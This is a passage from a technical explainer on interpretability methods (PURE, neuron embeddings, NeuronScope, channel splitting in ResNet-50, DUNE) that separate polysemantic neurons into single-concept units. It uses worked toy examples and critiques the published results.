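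Unlike activation clustering, PURE weights the lower units by their effect on the neuron and can leave out parts of the image far from where the neuron responded. These experiments don't separate the effects of the two differences. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that when a calculation takes the maximum over several positions, both relevance propagation and gradient times input send the whole signal back to the position with the maximum. An attribution that explains a map's maximum therefore excludes a boat elsewhere in the photograph, however much weight the neuron gives to boats. The CLIP crops also leave out much of the background, whereas the activation vectors cover the full image. A stronger baseline would cluster the layer's activations at only the position where the neuron peaks.

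Bağcı and colleagues later made a comparison that comes closer to this. They explained a version of DINOv2, taking vectors from individual image patches instead of whole images. They made one set of new units by clustering contributions and dividing the original neurons' weights accordingly, and another by clustering activations and using the cluster centres as directions. The table gives the results for both methods with k-means, and for a control that divided each neuron's weights at random.

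| How the new units were made | Coherence in DINOv2's own space | Prediction from one concept | Rank among five variants, by model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Activations | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| Random division | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |

The first score measures how similar a unit's top images are in the activation space of the layer being split, and activation clustering does much better on it. Bağcı and colleagues expected this, because the cluster centres are points in that same space. The second score measures how well one named concept predicts the unit's activation on new images, and contribution clustering does better on it. Three models that accept both images and text also compared the units' top images and ranked the activation-based units below even those from the random division.

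These results, from a different kind of network, support Dreyer and colleagues' choice of vector. But the two sets of units also compute their activations differently after the clustering, so some of the advantage may come from dividing the weights, which PURE doesn't do.

### Where PURE falls short

PURE can't determine how many concepts a neuron has. In ResNet-50, neurons 141 and 1177 seem to respond to three, so with k set to 2, at least one virtual neuron has to remain mixed. If the three groups are of similar size and about equally far apart, no merger is clearly better than another, and the result can depend on the initial centres. For a single-concept neuron, k-means still returns two clusters, and someone has to notice that they look the same. One could run several values of k and compare the distances, or use an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. Dreyer and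 colleagues suggest trying other clustering algorithms in future work.

Every image also gets exactly one label. The first section's image of a digit and a floret, with the vector (6, 6, 1, −1), lies 6.2 from the clock centre and 6.1 from the cauliflower centre, so PURE labels it a cauliflower, although the digits contributed just as much. The clock centre is farther away only because the faint clock pulled it inwards. An image with neither concept gets a label too. One with only the shared texture, (0, 0, 3, 0), would be slightly closer to the clock centre. A limit on the distance to the nearest centre could catch some of these cases, but the basic method doesn't include one.

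The centres depend entirely on the 100 strongest images. If the weight on digits were 3 instead of 2, clocks like the clear one would activate the unit at 9, while the large cauliflower would still activate it at 6. In a collection with at least 100 such clocks, the reference set might contain no cauliflowers, and PURE would find nothing to separate even though the unit would be as polysemantic as before. The experiments cover only penultimate layers, where the units below are probably already quite specific, and they rely on CLIP rather than on people. Dreyer and colleagues call for tests with human feedback and in controlled settings.

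As Hesse and colleagues point out, a virtual neuron isn't part of the network itself, so the closest one could come to removing the clock response would be to switch off the whole neuron whenever the nearest centre is the clock centre. This would do nothing for the digit-and-floret image, because PURE labels it a cauliflower, and the 6 from the digits would still reach the next layer. If PURE had labelled it a clock, the 6 from the cauliflower would be removed as well.

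## Neuron embeddings: the same grouping in GPT-2 small

PURE sorts photographs, but contribution vectors can also describe texts. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, a workshop paper by Alex Foote posted online in November 2024, uses them to cluster the texts that activate each neuron in GPT-2 small. Foote multiplies the vector entering a neuron element by element with the neuron's input weights and calls the product a neuron embedding. A neuron embedding is the same thing as a contribution vector, although Bağcı and colleagues don't list Foote's method in their table of earlier work.

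The neurons belong to GPT-2's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately. This vector is a running total to which all the earlier layers have added their outputs. The "earlier units" are therefore the vector's coordinates, whereas in PURE they were channels in the layer below.

### Collecting and clustering the excerpts

Foote ran 10,000 excerpts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, through the model. For each neuron, Foote kept up to 100 excerpts that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum activation. The maximum came from an earlier survey of a much larger dataset. Collecting the excerpts for the whole model took a few hours on one GPU.

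Foote kept the first 100 excerpts above the threshold, rather than the strongest 100, to include behaviours that appear below the peak. In the previous section's example, raising the weight on digits to 3 could keep cauliflowers out of the four-input unit's reference set. Foote's rule would also exclude them, because their activation of 6 is only 67% of the clocks' 9. With a weight of 2.5, the cauliflowers' activation would be 80% of the clocks', so the first 100 images above the threshold would include cauliflowers roughly in proportion to how common they are, while the strongest 100 could still all be clocks. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), which splits a neuron's weights without using any texts, reports that descriptions based on the strongest activations cover moderate ones poorly.

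A neuron has a separate activation at every token, and Foote takes the contribution vector only at the token where the activation peaks. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the words after that token can't affect the vector. Foote suggests that combining several tokens, perhaps in proportion to their activations, might represent the text better.

The distance between two excerpts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their contribution vectors. Foote uses agglomerative clustering, as O'Mahony and colleagues did, with a threshold of 0.5. Foote's tree diagrams show the average distance between the two groups at each merge, so the threshold presumably applies to that average. The original clock and cauliflower are 0.95 apart and stay separate. With the shared texture raised to 6, as in the first section, their distance drops to 0.49 and they merge, although the unit still responds to both.

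### Six clusters and a rare second behaviour

One neuron in the seventh of GPT-2 small's 12 layers gave six clusters. Each had its own theme, and excerpts that expressed the same idea in different words ended up together. The tree also shows which clusters are related. For example, the two about numbers of events lie near each other. Foote found that neurons like this, with several related but distinct behaviours, are quite common in GPT-2 small. They may be what Gurnee and colleagues call faceted rather than polysemantic, so six clusters needn't mean six unrelated concepts.

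Another neuron had one common behaviour and one rare one, and excerpts of the common behaviour outnumbered the others by almost 50 to 1. Someone reading 20 randomly chosen excerpts from such a neuron would have about a 67% chance of seeing only the common behaviour, and would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare one. Even then, a single odd excerpt among dozens that fit a clear pattern is easy to dismiss as noise. Clustering gathers the common excerpts into one group, which makes the rare ones easier to notice.

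However, this only works if the sample contains the exception. At a ratio of 50 to 1, about 14% of samples of 100 excerpts would miss it. If the limit of 100 applied to this neuron, the second cluster contained at most two excerpts. That is enough to suggest a second behaviour, but it would be worth searching for more texts of the same kind before accepting it.

Other clustering methods might have lost this group of two excerpts. O'Mahony and colleagues discard clusters of fewer than five images. K-means with two clusters is designed to minimise the spread within them, and separating 2 excerpts from the other 98 reduces that spread only slightly. By the formula behind Ward's criterion, splitting those 98 in half would reduce it more, even if the centres of the halves were only about 0.3 times as far apart as those of the real groups. Foote's method has no minimum cluster size, so it keeps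 rare behaviours, but it also gives every stray excerpt its own cluster.

### Weighted and unweighted inputs

Gurnee and colleagues had suggested clustering the vectors just before the MLP layer, without the weights, as a basic test for polysemanticity. Foote compared clustering with and without the weights across all neurons in GPT-2 small.

| Vectors clustered | Median distance within clusters | Median distance between clusters |
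|---|---|---|
| Plain input vectors | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Neuron embeddings | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The neuron embeddings form tighter clusters that lie farther apart. Foote concludes that the weights select the information that matters to the neuron, and expects the clusters to contain fewer mistakes. This is plausible for the same reason that sand and worktops shouldn't affect the grouping of clocks and cauliflowers.

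But each row measures distances in its own space, so the figures don't prove that the weighted clusters correspond better to concepts. For example, the same two images, the clock and the cauliflower, are 0.82 apart by their plain inputs and 0.95 apart by their contributions. If both versions used the same threshold, it also guarantees part of the pattern. When merging stops at an average distance of 0.5, the average distance within any cluster can't exceed 0.5, and the average distance between any two clusters can't be below 0.5.

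Cosine distances also depend on how similar the vectors in a space are overall. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), any two token vectors in a transformer language model tend to look similar, mostly because a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the calculation. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) show how such differences affect scores for image models. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP's space and 0.07 in DINOv3's. A score based on these similarities consistently rated features as closer to single-concept in CLIP's space, though the features weren't necessarily more coherent. This effect alone can't explain Foote's result, because it would lower both distances for the plain vectors, and the distance within their clusters is higher. A fairer test would judge both sets of clusters in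 a third space, as Dreyer and colleagues did with CLIP. Foote offers only an informal impression that the weighted clusters contained fewer errors.

A further reason for caution in a language model is that the contribution vector depends on the coordinates the network uses for its activations, even when the choice doesn't affect the neuron's own activation. Suppose the four-input unit received the sum and the difference of the digit and floret activations, each divided by √2, instead of the activations themselves. Converting the weights in the same way gives about (2.83, 0, 1, −1). The clock's inputs are then (2.12, 2.12, 1, 1) and the cauliflower's are (2.12, −2.12, 1, 1). The unit still activates at 6 on both, but both contribution vectors are now (6, 0, 1, −1), so clustering them can't separate the images. The plain inputs are still 0.82 apart, because the change is only a rotation.

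GPT-2's running total doesn't pass through a ReLU as PURE's channels do, so there is less reason to expect training to align its coordinates with concepts. The rogue dimensions suggest that these coordinates aren't interchangeable, but not that they match concepts. Still, Foote's clusters look meaningful, so for at least some neurons the coordinates apparently differ enough between concepts for clustering to separate them.

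### A penalty for sparse autoencoders

Foote also tried to use these vectors in training sparse autoencoders. The usual training loss penalizes reconstruction error and the total activation of the features. The activation penalty encourages each feature to be active on few inputs, but a rarely active feature can still respond to two unrelated things. Foote added a third penalty, which grows when the inputs that activate a feature have different contribution vectors.

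Comparing every pair of inputs during training would take too much computation, so Foote's method stores a running average of the input vectors that activated each feature. Each update combines 90% of the old average with 10% of the newest input. When a new input activates the feature, the method multiplies both the average and the new input by the feature's current weights and adds the cosine distance between the two products to the loss. The method stores the average before applying the feature's weights because those weights change during training.

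The test used a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, which recognised the handwritten digits in MNIST with 94.0% accuracy. Each autoencoder had 512 features and trained for one pass through the training images. The new penalty took effect after 200 steps, about 40% of the way through training.

| Measure | Standard autoencoder | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the reconstruction replaces the layer (percentage points) | 1.5 | 4.6 |
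| Mean squared reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Features active on an image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Test images that activate a feature | 7 | 32 |
| Features that never activate | 23.8% | 3.7% |
| Mean distance between a feature's contribution vectors | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The penalty roughly tripled the loss of accuracy. It also raised the number of features active on an image from about 12 to about 47, close to the 64 neurons that the autoencoder was supposed to make easier to read. But the distances between each feature's contribution vectors fell, and far fewer features were dead (never active). Foote didn't investigate why, but guessed that the penalty makes the autoencoder use more of its features.

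The smaller distances are weak evidence of single-concept features, because the penalty directly trains the autoencoder to reduce them. They can also shrink when a feature merely copies a polysemantic unit. For example, an autoencoder feature that took its input only from the four-input unit would have one non-zero contribution, which would be 6 for both the clock and the cauliflower. The distance between the two vectors would be zero, so the feature would incur no penalty.

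Foote thinks the features became broader but more unified, and tentatively finds them easier to interpret. One of them responds to lines or curves across the middle of the image and makes the network more likely to answer 9, 6 or 4. That could be a single visual feature, but someone looking for digits might call it a mixture. Foote describes the experiment as early work on a toy model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a similar aim in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and gives single-concept features more weight in the reconstruction loss. Its features scored higher for interpretability, but the method estimates which features are single-concept from the variance of activations, not from contribution vectors.

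### Grouping by meaning

Contribution clusters come without labels, so someone still has to read the excerpts and decide what each cluster is about. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with written explanations instead. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, writes several explanations of what triggers it, and splits them into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when". An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and HDBSCAN groups those with similar meanings. The condition nearest the centre of each group becomes that group's explanation.

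The last step improves these explanations by trial and error. Another language model predicts the neuron's activations on new texts from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. GPT-4o proposes eight new versions of the explanation per round, for up to five rounds. Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. The method found about five groups per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other models.

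The grouping can count one trigger several times and drop another, so these numbers are not reliable counts of concepts. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, one explanation is the word "Rolla", the name of a town in Missouri. Another is towns known for a particular institution, and a third is any town in the world. Each more or less includes the one before it. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, three of the six final explanations concern the # symbol or the start of a comment in computer code. Words for calculating and computing, which appeared in the first raw explanation, are missing from the final six.

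*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 strongly activating excerpts for each neuron, clusters them by meaning into five groups, and has a language model describe each group. The grouping therefore doesn't rely on a model to identify every trigger first, and a larger sample should contain more of the rare ones. But a rare trigger still needs enough examples to influence one of the five groups, and the method may miss behaviours that are hard to put into words.

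Grouping by meaning can separate concepts that contribution vectors fail to separate. Even if the earlier layer has already mixed digits with florets, a model describing the images could still name both clocks and cauliflowers. But if it described both as "pale round objects", they would fall into one group even when their contribution vectors are almost at right angles. Descriptions also can't show whether forks and spoons activate a cutlery unit through the same inputs, which matters for giving each its own weights.

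## Rewiring one channel of a ResNet-50 into two

Giving each group of inputs its own weights turns a virtual split into an explicit one. Hesse and colleagues did this in April 2025, in a short paper they presented at a computer vision workshop that June. Their main example, channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They replaced it with one channel for clocks, one for cauliflowers and a third that keeps the total right.

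### Finding a channel that two classes rely on

The method starts from ImageNet's class labels. For each image, Hesse and colleagues compute every channel's share of the attribution, which is roughly how much of the evidence for the class comes through that channel. A channel counts as relevant to a class if its share exceeds 0.03 in over 75% of the class's images. The layer has 2,048 channels, so an equal share would be about 0.0005, and the threshold is about 60 times that. A channel that contributes a little to dozens of classes would not count as relevant to any of them, even if it responds to many unrelated things. This is presumably one reason why the abstract describes splitting only "a specific kind of polysemantic channel".

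If a channel is relevant to two classes, Hesse and colleagues test whether both activate it through the same inputs. They average the contribution vectors over the images of each class and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. If the similarity is below 0.5, they treat the channel as polysemantic. Channel 1660 is just below this threshold, with a similarity of 0.47 between digital clocks and cauliflowers.

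The clock and the cauliflower in the four-input example had a similarity of only 0.05, but that was for two single images. Individual photographs vary in ways unrelated to the concept, and averaging removes much of this variation, which usually raises the similarity. A real channel probably also has more shared inputs. If the shared texture and the inhibiting pattern both had activations of 4 instead of 1, the vectors would be (6, 0, 4, −4) and (0, 6, 4, −4). Their similarity would be 32/68, or 0.47, the same as for channel 1660, and the unit's activation would still be 6 on both images.

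Hesse and colleagues picked all these thresholds by hand, but they checked the 0.5 against WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They didn't want to count a channel as polysemantic for being relevant to two breeds of dog, for example, because it probably responds to something that dogs have in common. Two words have a high path similarity in WordNet if few steps separate them. For every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel, Hesse and colleagues plotted the path similarity of the two labels against the cosine similarity of the average contribution vectors. Below a cosine similarity of 0.5, the labels of almost all the pairs were far apart in WordNet.

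This supports the threshold only indirectly, because Hesse and colleagues use closeness in WordNet as a stand-in for similar meaning, and similar meaning as a stand-in for similar appearance. An orange and a tennis ball are far apart in WordNet but are both round. A channel for round objects could be relevant to both, and the rule would call it polysemantic if it recognised them through different inputs. Most pairs of ImageNet classes are probably far apart in WordNet, so the low path similarities below the threshold are informative mainly if the pairs above it are closer.

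### Labels instead of clusters

ImageNet's labels, not a clustering algorithm, separate the clock images from the cauliflower images. This avoids some of the problems that PURE has with k-means and also keeps the weaker concept from being overlooked. Even if clock images filled the channel's whole reference set, the cauliflower class would still count as long as the channel's share of the attribution passed the threshold.

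However, the method can find only concepts that have a label. Dreyer and colleagues used PURE to split a neuron that responded to printed letters and orcas. ImageNet has a class for orcas but none for letters, so the detection rule could find the letters only through a class whose photographs usually contain some, such as menus. The method also can't separate two concepts within one class, like the shopfronts and rows of produce that Nguyen and colleagues found for the grocery store unit.

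### Two copies and a residual

To split the channel, Hesse and colleagues make two copies of it. From the clock copy they delete every input that contributes mainly on cauliflower images, which means setting its weight to zero. From the cauliflower copy they delete every input that contributes mainly on clock images. Both copies keep the inputs that contribute to a similar extent on both classes, so simply adding the copies would count those inputs twice. A third channel, the residual, therefore holds only the shared inputs, and the network subtracts it once:

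original channel = clock copy + cauliflower copy − residual.

The three channels recover the original exactly on every image if no input is deleted from both the clock copy and the cauliflower copy. An input deleted from neither copy is present in all three channels, so its contribution counts 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 time. An input deleted from only one copy is present in the other copy and nowhere else, so it also counts once. An input deleted from both would be missing from all three channels, and the result would be wrong by that input's contribution. A bias also counts once if all three channels have it, because b + b − b = b.

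In the four-input example, the clock copy loses the florets and the cauliflower copy loses the digits. The residual keeps the shared texture and the inhibiting pattern. This is what each channel receives from the clock photograph:

| Earlier unit detects | Original | Clock copy | Cauliflower copy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6 | 6 | deleted | deleted |
| Florets | 0 | deleted | 0 | deleted |
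| Shared texture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inhibiting pattern | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pre-activation | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The recombined value is 6 + 0 − 0 = 6, which is correct. On the cauliflower photograph, the two copies' values are swapped, and the total is again 6. The image with both a digit and a floret, which PURE had to label as one or the other, now activates both copies at 6, so the total is 12, as it was originally.

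Neither keeping nor removing the residual switches off one concept completely while preserving the full response to the other, because the concepts share inputs. Suppose the texture's activation rises to 3, so the shared inputs add up to 2 and both photographs activate the original unit at 8. On the cauliflower, the clock copy is at 2, the cauliflower copy at 8 and the residual at 2. Switching off only the clock copy leaves 8 − 2 = 6, so the unit loses part of its response to cauliflowers. Switching off the residual as well leaves the full 8, but the clock photograph then still activates the cauliflower copy at 2.

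A real ResNet-50 does more to the channel after the weighted sum. In the code of PyTorch, the library that supplied the trained network, batch normalization comes next, which at test time just rescales and shifts the channel. The network then adds the value the channel had on entering the block, a short group of layers, before applying the ReLU. The shift and the added value don't affect the recovery if all three channels receive them, again because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but the channels have to be recombined before the ReLU.

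Channel 1660 also receives the previous block's output for that channel, which is added at the end of the block. Dividing the last convolution's weights doesn't change this added value, so if it already mixes clocks and cauliflowers, that part of the mixture remains.

### The rule for deleting inputs

Everything so far assumes a way to decide that an input contributes "mainly" on one class. Write r_i for the average contribution of input i on clock images and s_i for its average on cauliflower images. The printed rule, the paper's inequality (5), uses a factor ρ below 1. It amounts to deleting input i from the clock copy if

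r_i < ρ s_i,

and from the cauliflower copy if s_i < ρ r_i.

With ρ = 0.5, this works as intended for three of the four inputs. The digits have r = 6 and s = 0, and since 0 is less than 3, the cauliflower copy loses them. The clock copy likewise loses the florets. The shared texture has r = s = 1, and since 1 isn't less than 0.5, it stays in both copies. But the inhibiting pattern has r = s = −1, and since −1 is less than −0.5, both copies and the residual lose it. On the clock, the clock copy activates at 7, the cauliflower copy at 1 and the residual at 1. Adding the two copies and subtracting the residual gives 7 + 1 − 1 = 7, although the original unit gives 6.

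This can only happen to inputs that inhibit the channel on both classes. If both conditions hold, then r_i < ρ s_i < ρ² r_i, and since ρ² is less than 1, r_i must be negative. Such inputs are probably common, because the activations entering this convolution have just passed through a ReLU. They are never negative, so any input with a negative weight inhibits the channel whenever it is active. Every such input that is about equally active on clocks and cauliflowers would disappear.

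Comparing absolute values solves the problem. The inhibiting pattern then has a magnitude of 1 on both classes, so it stays in all three channels and the total is 6. More generally, |r_i| and |s_i| can't each be smaller than the other, so no input is ever in both deleted sets and the recovery is always exact.

This calculation uses the printed formula. The code that Hesse and colleagues released may compare magnitudes, in which case only the notation is wrong. That seems quite likely, because Bağcı and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, use absolute values in their corresponding rule.

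Hesse and colleagues choose ρ automatically. For each candidate value, they build the copies and run the training images of both classes through them. On each clock image, they sum the absolute activations of the clock copy and divide by the same sum for the cauliflower copy. They do the reverse on each cauliflower image, average the ratios within each class and keep the ρ that gives the largest sum of the two averages. This favors copies that activate strongly on their own class and stay near zero on the other. However, a ratio grows without limit as its denominator approaches zero. In the four-input example, the cauliflower copy's activation is exactly 0 on the clock photograph, so the ratio would be infinite. On real images, a few photographs where the wrong copy is almost inactive could determine the choice of ρ.

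### How the new channels respond

Hesse and colleagues report each new channel's activation as a percentage of the original channel's. The two copies reached 114% and 125% on their intended classes. On the other class, the figures were −9% and −21%, and the residual stayed near zero. These figures exclude images where channel 1660's share of the attribution fell below the detection threshold, because a percentage of the original activation means little when the concept is absent. At least 75% of the images remained.

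So the copies separate the two classes. Some of the contrast comes from the choice of ρ, which Hesse and colleagues picked to make the copies differ on these classes. But no choice of ρ could separate the classes if the inputs responded to both alike, so a difference this large suggests that clocks and cauliflowers activate the channel through largely different inputs.

Deleting an input raises a copy's activation only if the input was inhibiting it. For the clock copy to exceed the original on clock images, the deleted inputs must together have been inhibiting the channel on those images. The 114% and 125% therefore don't show that the new channels are better detectors than the original. When the residual is near zero, the two copies' percentages must add up to about 100%, so if one rises well above 100%, the other must be negative. The negative figures also show that Hesse and colleagues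 measured the activations before the ReLU, which never outputs negative values.

Clocks and cauliflowers could share many inputs even with a residual near zero. In the version of the example with a similarity of 0.47, the two shared inputs contribute 4 and −4 on both photographs. These cancel in the residual, but both raise the cosine similarity. Channel 1660 may also have shared inputs that excite and inhibit it about equally.

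The paper gives the two negative figures, −9% and −21%, one way round in its table and the other way round in its text. The table is more plausible because its figures for the copies add up to 114 − 9 = 105% for one class and 125 − 21 = 104% for the other. With the negative figures swapped, the sums would be 93% and 116%, which are much harder to reconcile with exact recovery.

Even 105% and 104% are too high. If the three channels recover the original exactly, the copies minus the residual should give 100%. Summing or averaging the activations over all positions in the map would preserve this, and so would averaging the resulting percentages over images. Rounding accounts for about one percentage point. The supplement explains which images are counted but not how a whole map of activations becomes a single number, so that step may be the cause. For instance, if each map were reduced to its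 maximum, the two copies' maxima could come from different positions and add up to more than the original's maximum. But the wrong copy's maximum would be negative only if that copy were negative at every position in the image, which seems unlikely.

The printed deletion rule would also produce sums above 100%. In the four-input example it gave 7 instead of 6, or 117%, because it deleted an inhibiting input. However, it would also remove from the residual the inputs that could cancel the shared excitatory ones. With contributions of 4 and −4, the residual would be 4 instead of 0. A residual near zero therefore fits better with a rule that compares magnitudes, unless the two classes share almost no excitatory inputs. The published numbers aren't enough to determine which rule was used, but running the released code with both versions probably would be.

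### Clearer pictures, with some cauliflower left

Hesse and colleagues also used activation maximization to generate an image for the original channel, 1660, and for each copy. The original channel's image blends its two concepts. The copies' images are clearer, with one resembling digital clocks and the other cauliflowers.

The clock copy's image still contains traces of cauliflower, even though photographs of cauliflowers push the copy below zero on average. Activation maximization can combine patterns in ways that no photograph does, and it can include florets wherever they strengthen an input that the copy has kept. The copy still has the shared inputs, and some of the inputs classed as clock inputs may themselves be polysemantic.

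The paper also shows patches of the photographs that most activate the channels. Hesse and colleagues took the top 16 photographs for each channel and, when these included both classes, chose three patches from each class. This selection partly explains the even mixture shown for the original channel, which may well respond more strongly to one of its concepts.

### Two concepts at a time

The construction divides a channel between exactly two concepts, so both copies can respond to a third concept even when the recombined value is correct. Suppose the four-input unit had a fifth input, a wheel detector with a weight of 2. Wheels appear in neither the clock nor the cauliflower images, so the input's average contribution is zero on both classes. Neither deletion condition holds, so all three channels keep the input. A photograph of a wheel that activates the detector at 3 then puts both copies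 and the residual at 6. The recombined value is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, which is correct, but the clock copy now responds to wheels as strongly as to clocks, and the cauliflower copy responds to wheels equally strongly. This would not show up in percentages measured only on clock and cauliflower images.

The arithmetic could be extended to more than two concepts. If k copies share a channel's inputs and m of them keep a particular input, the residual has to subtract that input m − 1 times, which one residual channel can do with suitably scaled weights. Detecting the concepts is harder, because comparing classes in pairs doesn't show how many concepts a channel has. If a channel is relevant to four breeds of dog and two kinds of clock, there are fifteen pairs of classes but perhaps only two concepts. Classes that activate the channel in the same way would have to be merged, which brings back the clustering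 that the labels had made unnecessary.

Shared inputs limit the method even with two concepts. In the first section's variant of the example, with the texture's activation raised to 6 on both images, the original unit activates at 11 and the clock copy still activates at 5 on the cauliflower. With a similarity of 0.51, this unit would narrowly miss counting as polysemantic. So besides excluding units that respond to different dog breeds, the threshold also tends to exclude units whose copies would stay mixed. The results for channel 1660 may therefore be better than we should expect for polysemantic channels in general.

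Bağcı and colleagues argue for a different method because this one needs labels, adds a residual that has no interpretation, and has been demonstrated only on convolutional networks. Hesse and colleagues also ran their experiments on only one layer, the last convolution of ResNet-50. They say they could have used an earlier layer but chose this one for simplicity and because they suspected that the more meaningful concepts of late layers would be easier to separate.

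## DUNE: splitting a whole layer with exact recovery

DUNE, which Bağcı and colleagues posted in May 2026 and later revised, clusters a unit's contribution vectors, as PURE does, and then divides the unit's incoming weights among subunits, one for each cluster. It can make any number of subunits and needs neither labels nor a residual channel. The subunits add up to the original unit on every input, so DUNE can split all the units in a layer without changing the network's output. It was originally called ELUDe, for "explicit, lossless, unsupervised disentanglement".

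### Hundreds of thousands of activations

DUNE treats every position in an image separately, whereas PURE works from a unit's 100 strongest images. In a convolutional network, a position is a point on the channel's map. In a vision transformer, it is a token. These networks cut the image into square patches, and a token is either the vector for one patch or an extra vector that summarises the whole image. To limit storage, Bağcı and colleagues sample two random tokens from each ImageNet training image, about 2.6 million in all. In their main experiment, DUNE keeps the 400,000 tokens that activate the unit most.

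That is about 15% of the sample, so many of these activations are only moderate. Including them makes it less likely that one concept crowds out another, as clocks with activations of 9 crowded out cauliflowers with activations of 6 in the PURE example. But some of the weaker activations may not reflect any clear concept, and the clustering has to handle them.

DUNE then computes each token's contribution vector and scales it to length one.

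### How HDBSCAN chooses the clusters

DUNE replaces PURE's k-means with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of vectors without needing the number of groups in advance. Roughly, HDBSCAN links all the vectors, then removes the links from longest to shortest, so that the vectors separate into groups. It treats vectors in sparse regions as farther from their neighbours than they are, which stops a few stray vectors from connecting two groups.

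The result depends on a minimum cluster size, which Bağcı and colleagues usually set to 1,000. When a group breaks in two and both parts have at least 1,000 vectors, HDBSCAN counts them as separate clusters. If only one part is that large, the original cluster continues, and the vectors in the smaller part drop out of it.

Suppose a unit's tokens included 2,000 clocks, 1,500 cauliflowers and 300 wheels. If the wheels separated from the rest first, HDBSCAN would leave them out as noise because there would be too few to form a cluster. The clocks and cauliflowers would then become two clusters. If the clocks later split into 1,200 round ones and 800 square ones, they would still count as one cluster, because there are fewer square clocks than the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of 500, round and square clocks would be separate clusters. DUNE uses a setting that always takes the last clusters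 to form, which gives the finest division the minimum allows.

HDBSCAN also gives each vector a membership probability between 0 and 1. The square clocks would still belong to the clock cluster, but with a lower probability than the round ones because they dropped out earlier.

A concept found in only one ImageNet class could easily miss the minimum of 1,000, even if it activates the unit strongly, because each class has only about 2,600 sampled tokens and many of them show background. By contrast, Foote's method for GPT-2 small could keep a cluster of two excerpts.

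### Dividing the weights

DUNE next averages the vectors in each cluster, weighted by membership probability, and scales the average to length one to get the cluster's representative. Each input j's score in cluster c is |r_cj|, the magnitude of its entry in that cluster's representative, so strong inhibition counts as much as strong excitation.

A group S of clusters leads on input j if

ρ × (lowest score in S) > (highest score outside S).

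The margin ρ is above 0 and at most 1, and a lower value requires the group's scores to exceed the others by a larger factor. At ρ = 0.5, every score in the group must be more than twice every score outside it. If several groups qualify, DUNE takes the smallest. One can find it by sorting the scores from highest to lowest and keeping those up to the first score where the next is less than ρ times as large.

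With K clusters, |S| of them in the leading group, and an original weight W_j, subunit c receives the weight

- W_j / |S| if c belongs to the leading group
- 0 if another group leads without c
- W_j / K if no group leads.

For example, three clusters might have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. At ρ = 0.5, the first doesn't lead alone, because half of 0.9 is less than 0.8. The first two lead together, because half of 0.8 is more than 0.1, so their two subunits each get half the weight and the third gets none.

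The original rule required exactly one group to qualify. With scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, both the first cluster alone and the first two together qualify, so each of the three subunits would have received a third of the weight. Under the revised rule, the first subunit gets all the weight, which seems more sensible.

The four-input unit has two clusters, whose representatives are about (0.97, 0, 0.16, −0.16) for clocks and (0, 0.97, 0.16, −0.16) for cauliflowers. At any margin, the clock cluster leads on digits, the cauliflower cluster leads on florets, and neither leads on the two shared inputs.

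| Earlier unit detects | Original weight | Clock subunit | Cauliflower subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Florets | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared texture | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inhibiting pattern | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The clock photograph activates the clock subunit at 6 and the cauliflower subunit at 0, and the photograph with both a digit and a floret activates both at 6. If the texture's activation rises to 6, the clock photograph activates the subunits at 8.5 and 2.5, which add up to the original unit's 11. Hesse and colleagues' method would have given the cauliflower copy an activation of 5, because each copy keeps the full weight of every shared input.

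Inputs that matter to neither cluster also end up in every subunit. If the unit had a wheel detector as an input with a weight of 2, but wheels formed no cluster, each of the two subunits would get a weight of 1, and its response to a wheel would be 3 instead of 6. With eight subunits, each response would be 0.75. Adding subunits therefore weakens each one's response to concepts that formed no cluster but doesn't remove it.

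The subunits' biases must also sum to the original unit's bias. DUNE averages the fraction of each input's weight that a subunit received, then multiplies the original bias by that average. In the example, the clock subunit's fractions are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so it gets half the bias. This choice is somewhat arbitrary because the average ignores how large the weights are, but the bias is a constant, so it doesn't affect which images activate a subunit most.

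### When the clusters are right but the subunits are still mixed

The subunits may fail to separate two kinds of image even when the clustering is correct. In one variant of the four-input unit in the first section, the first input responded to both digits and florets, so the contribution vectors were (6, 0, 1, −1) for the clock and (4, 2, 1, −1) for the cauliflower. If HDBSCAN puts the two kinds of image into separate clusters, the first input scores 0.97 for clocks and 0.85 for cauliflowers. At ρ = 0.5 neither score is far enough ahead, so each subunit gets a weight of 1.

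| Photograph | Clock subunit at ρ = 0.5 | Cauliflower subunit at ρ = 0.5 | Clock subunit at ρ = 0.9 | Cauliflower subunit at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cauliflower | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

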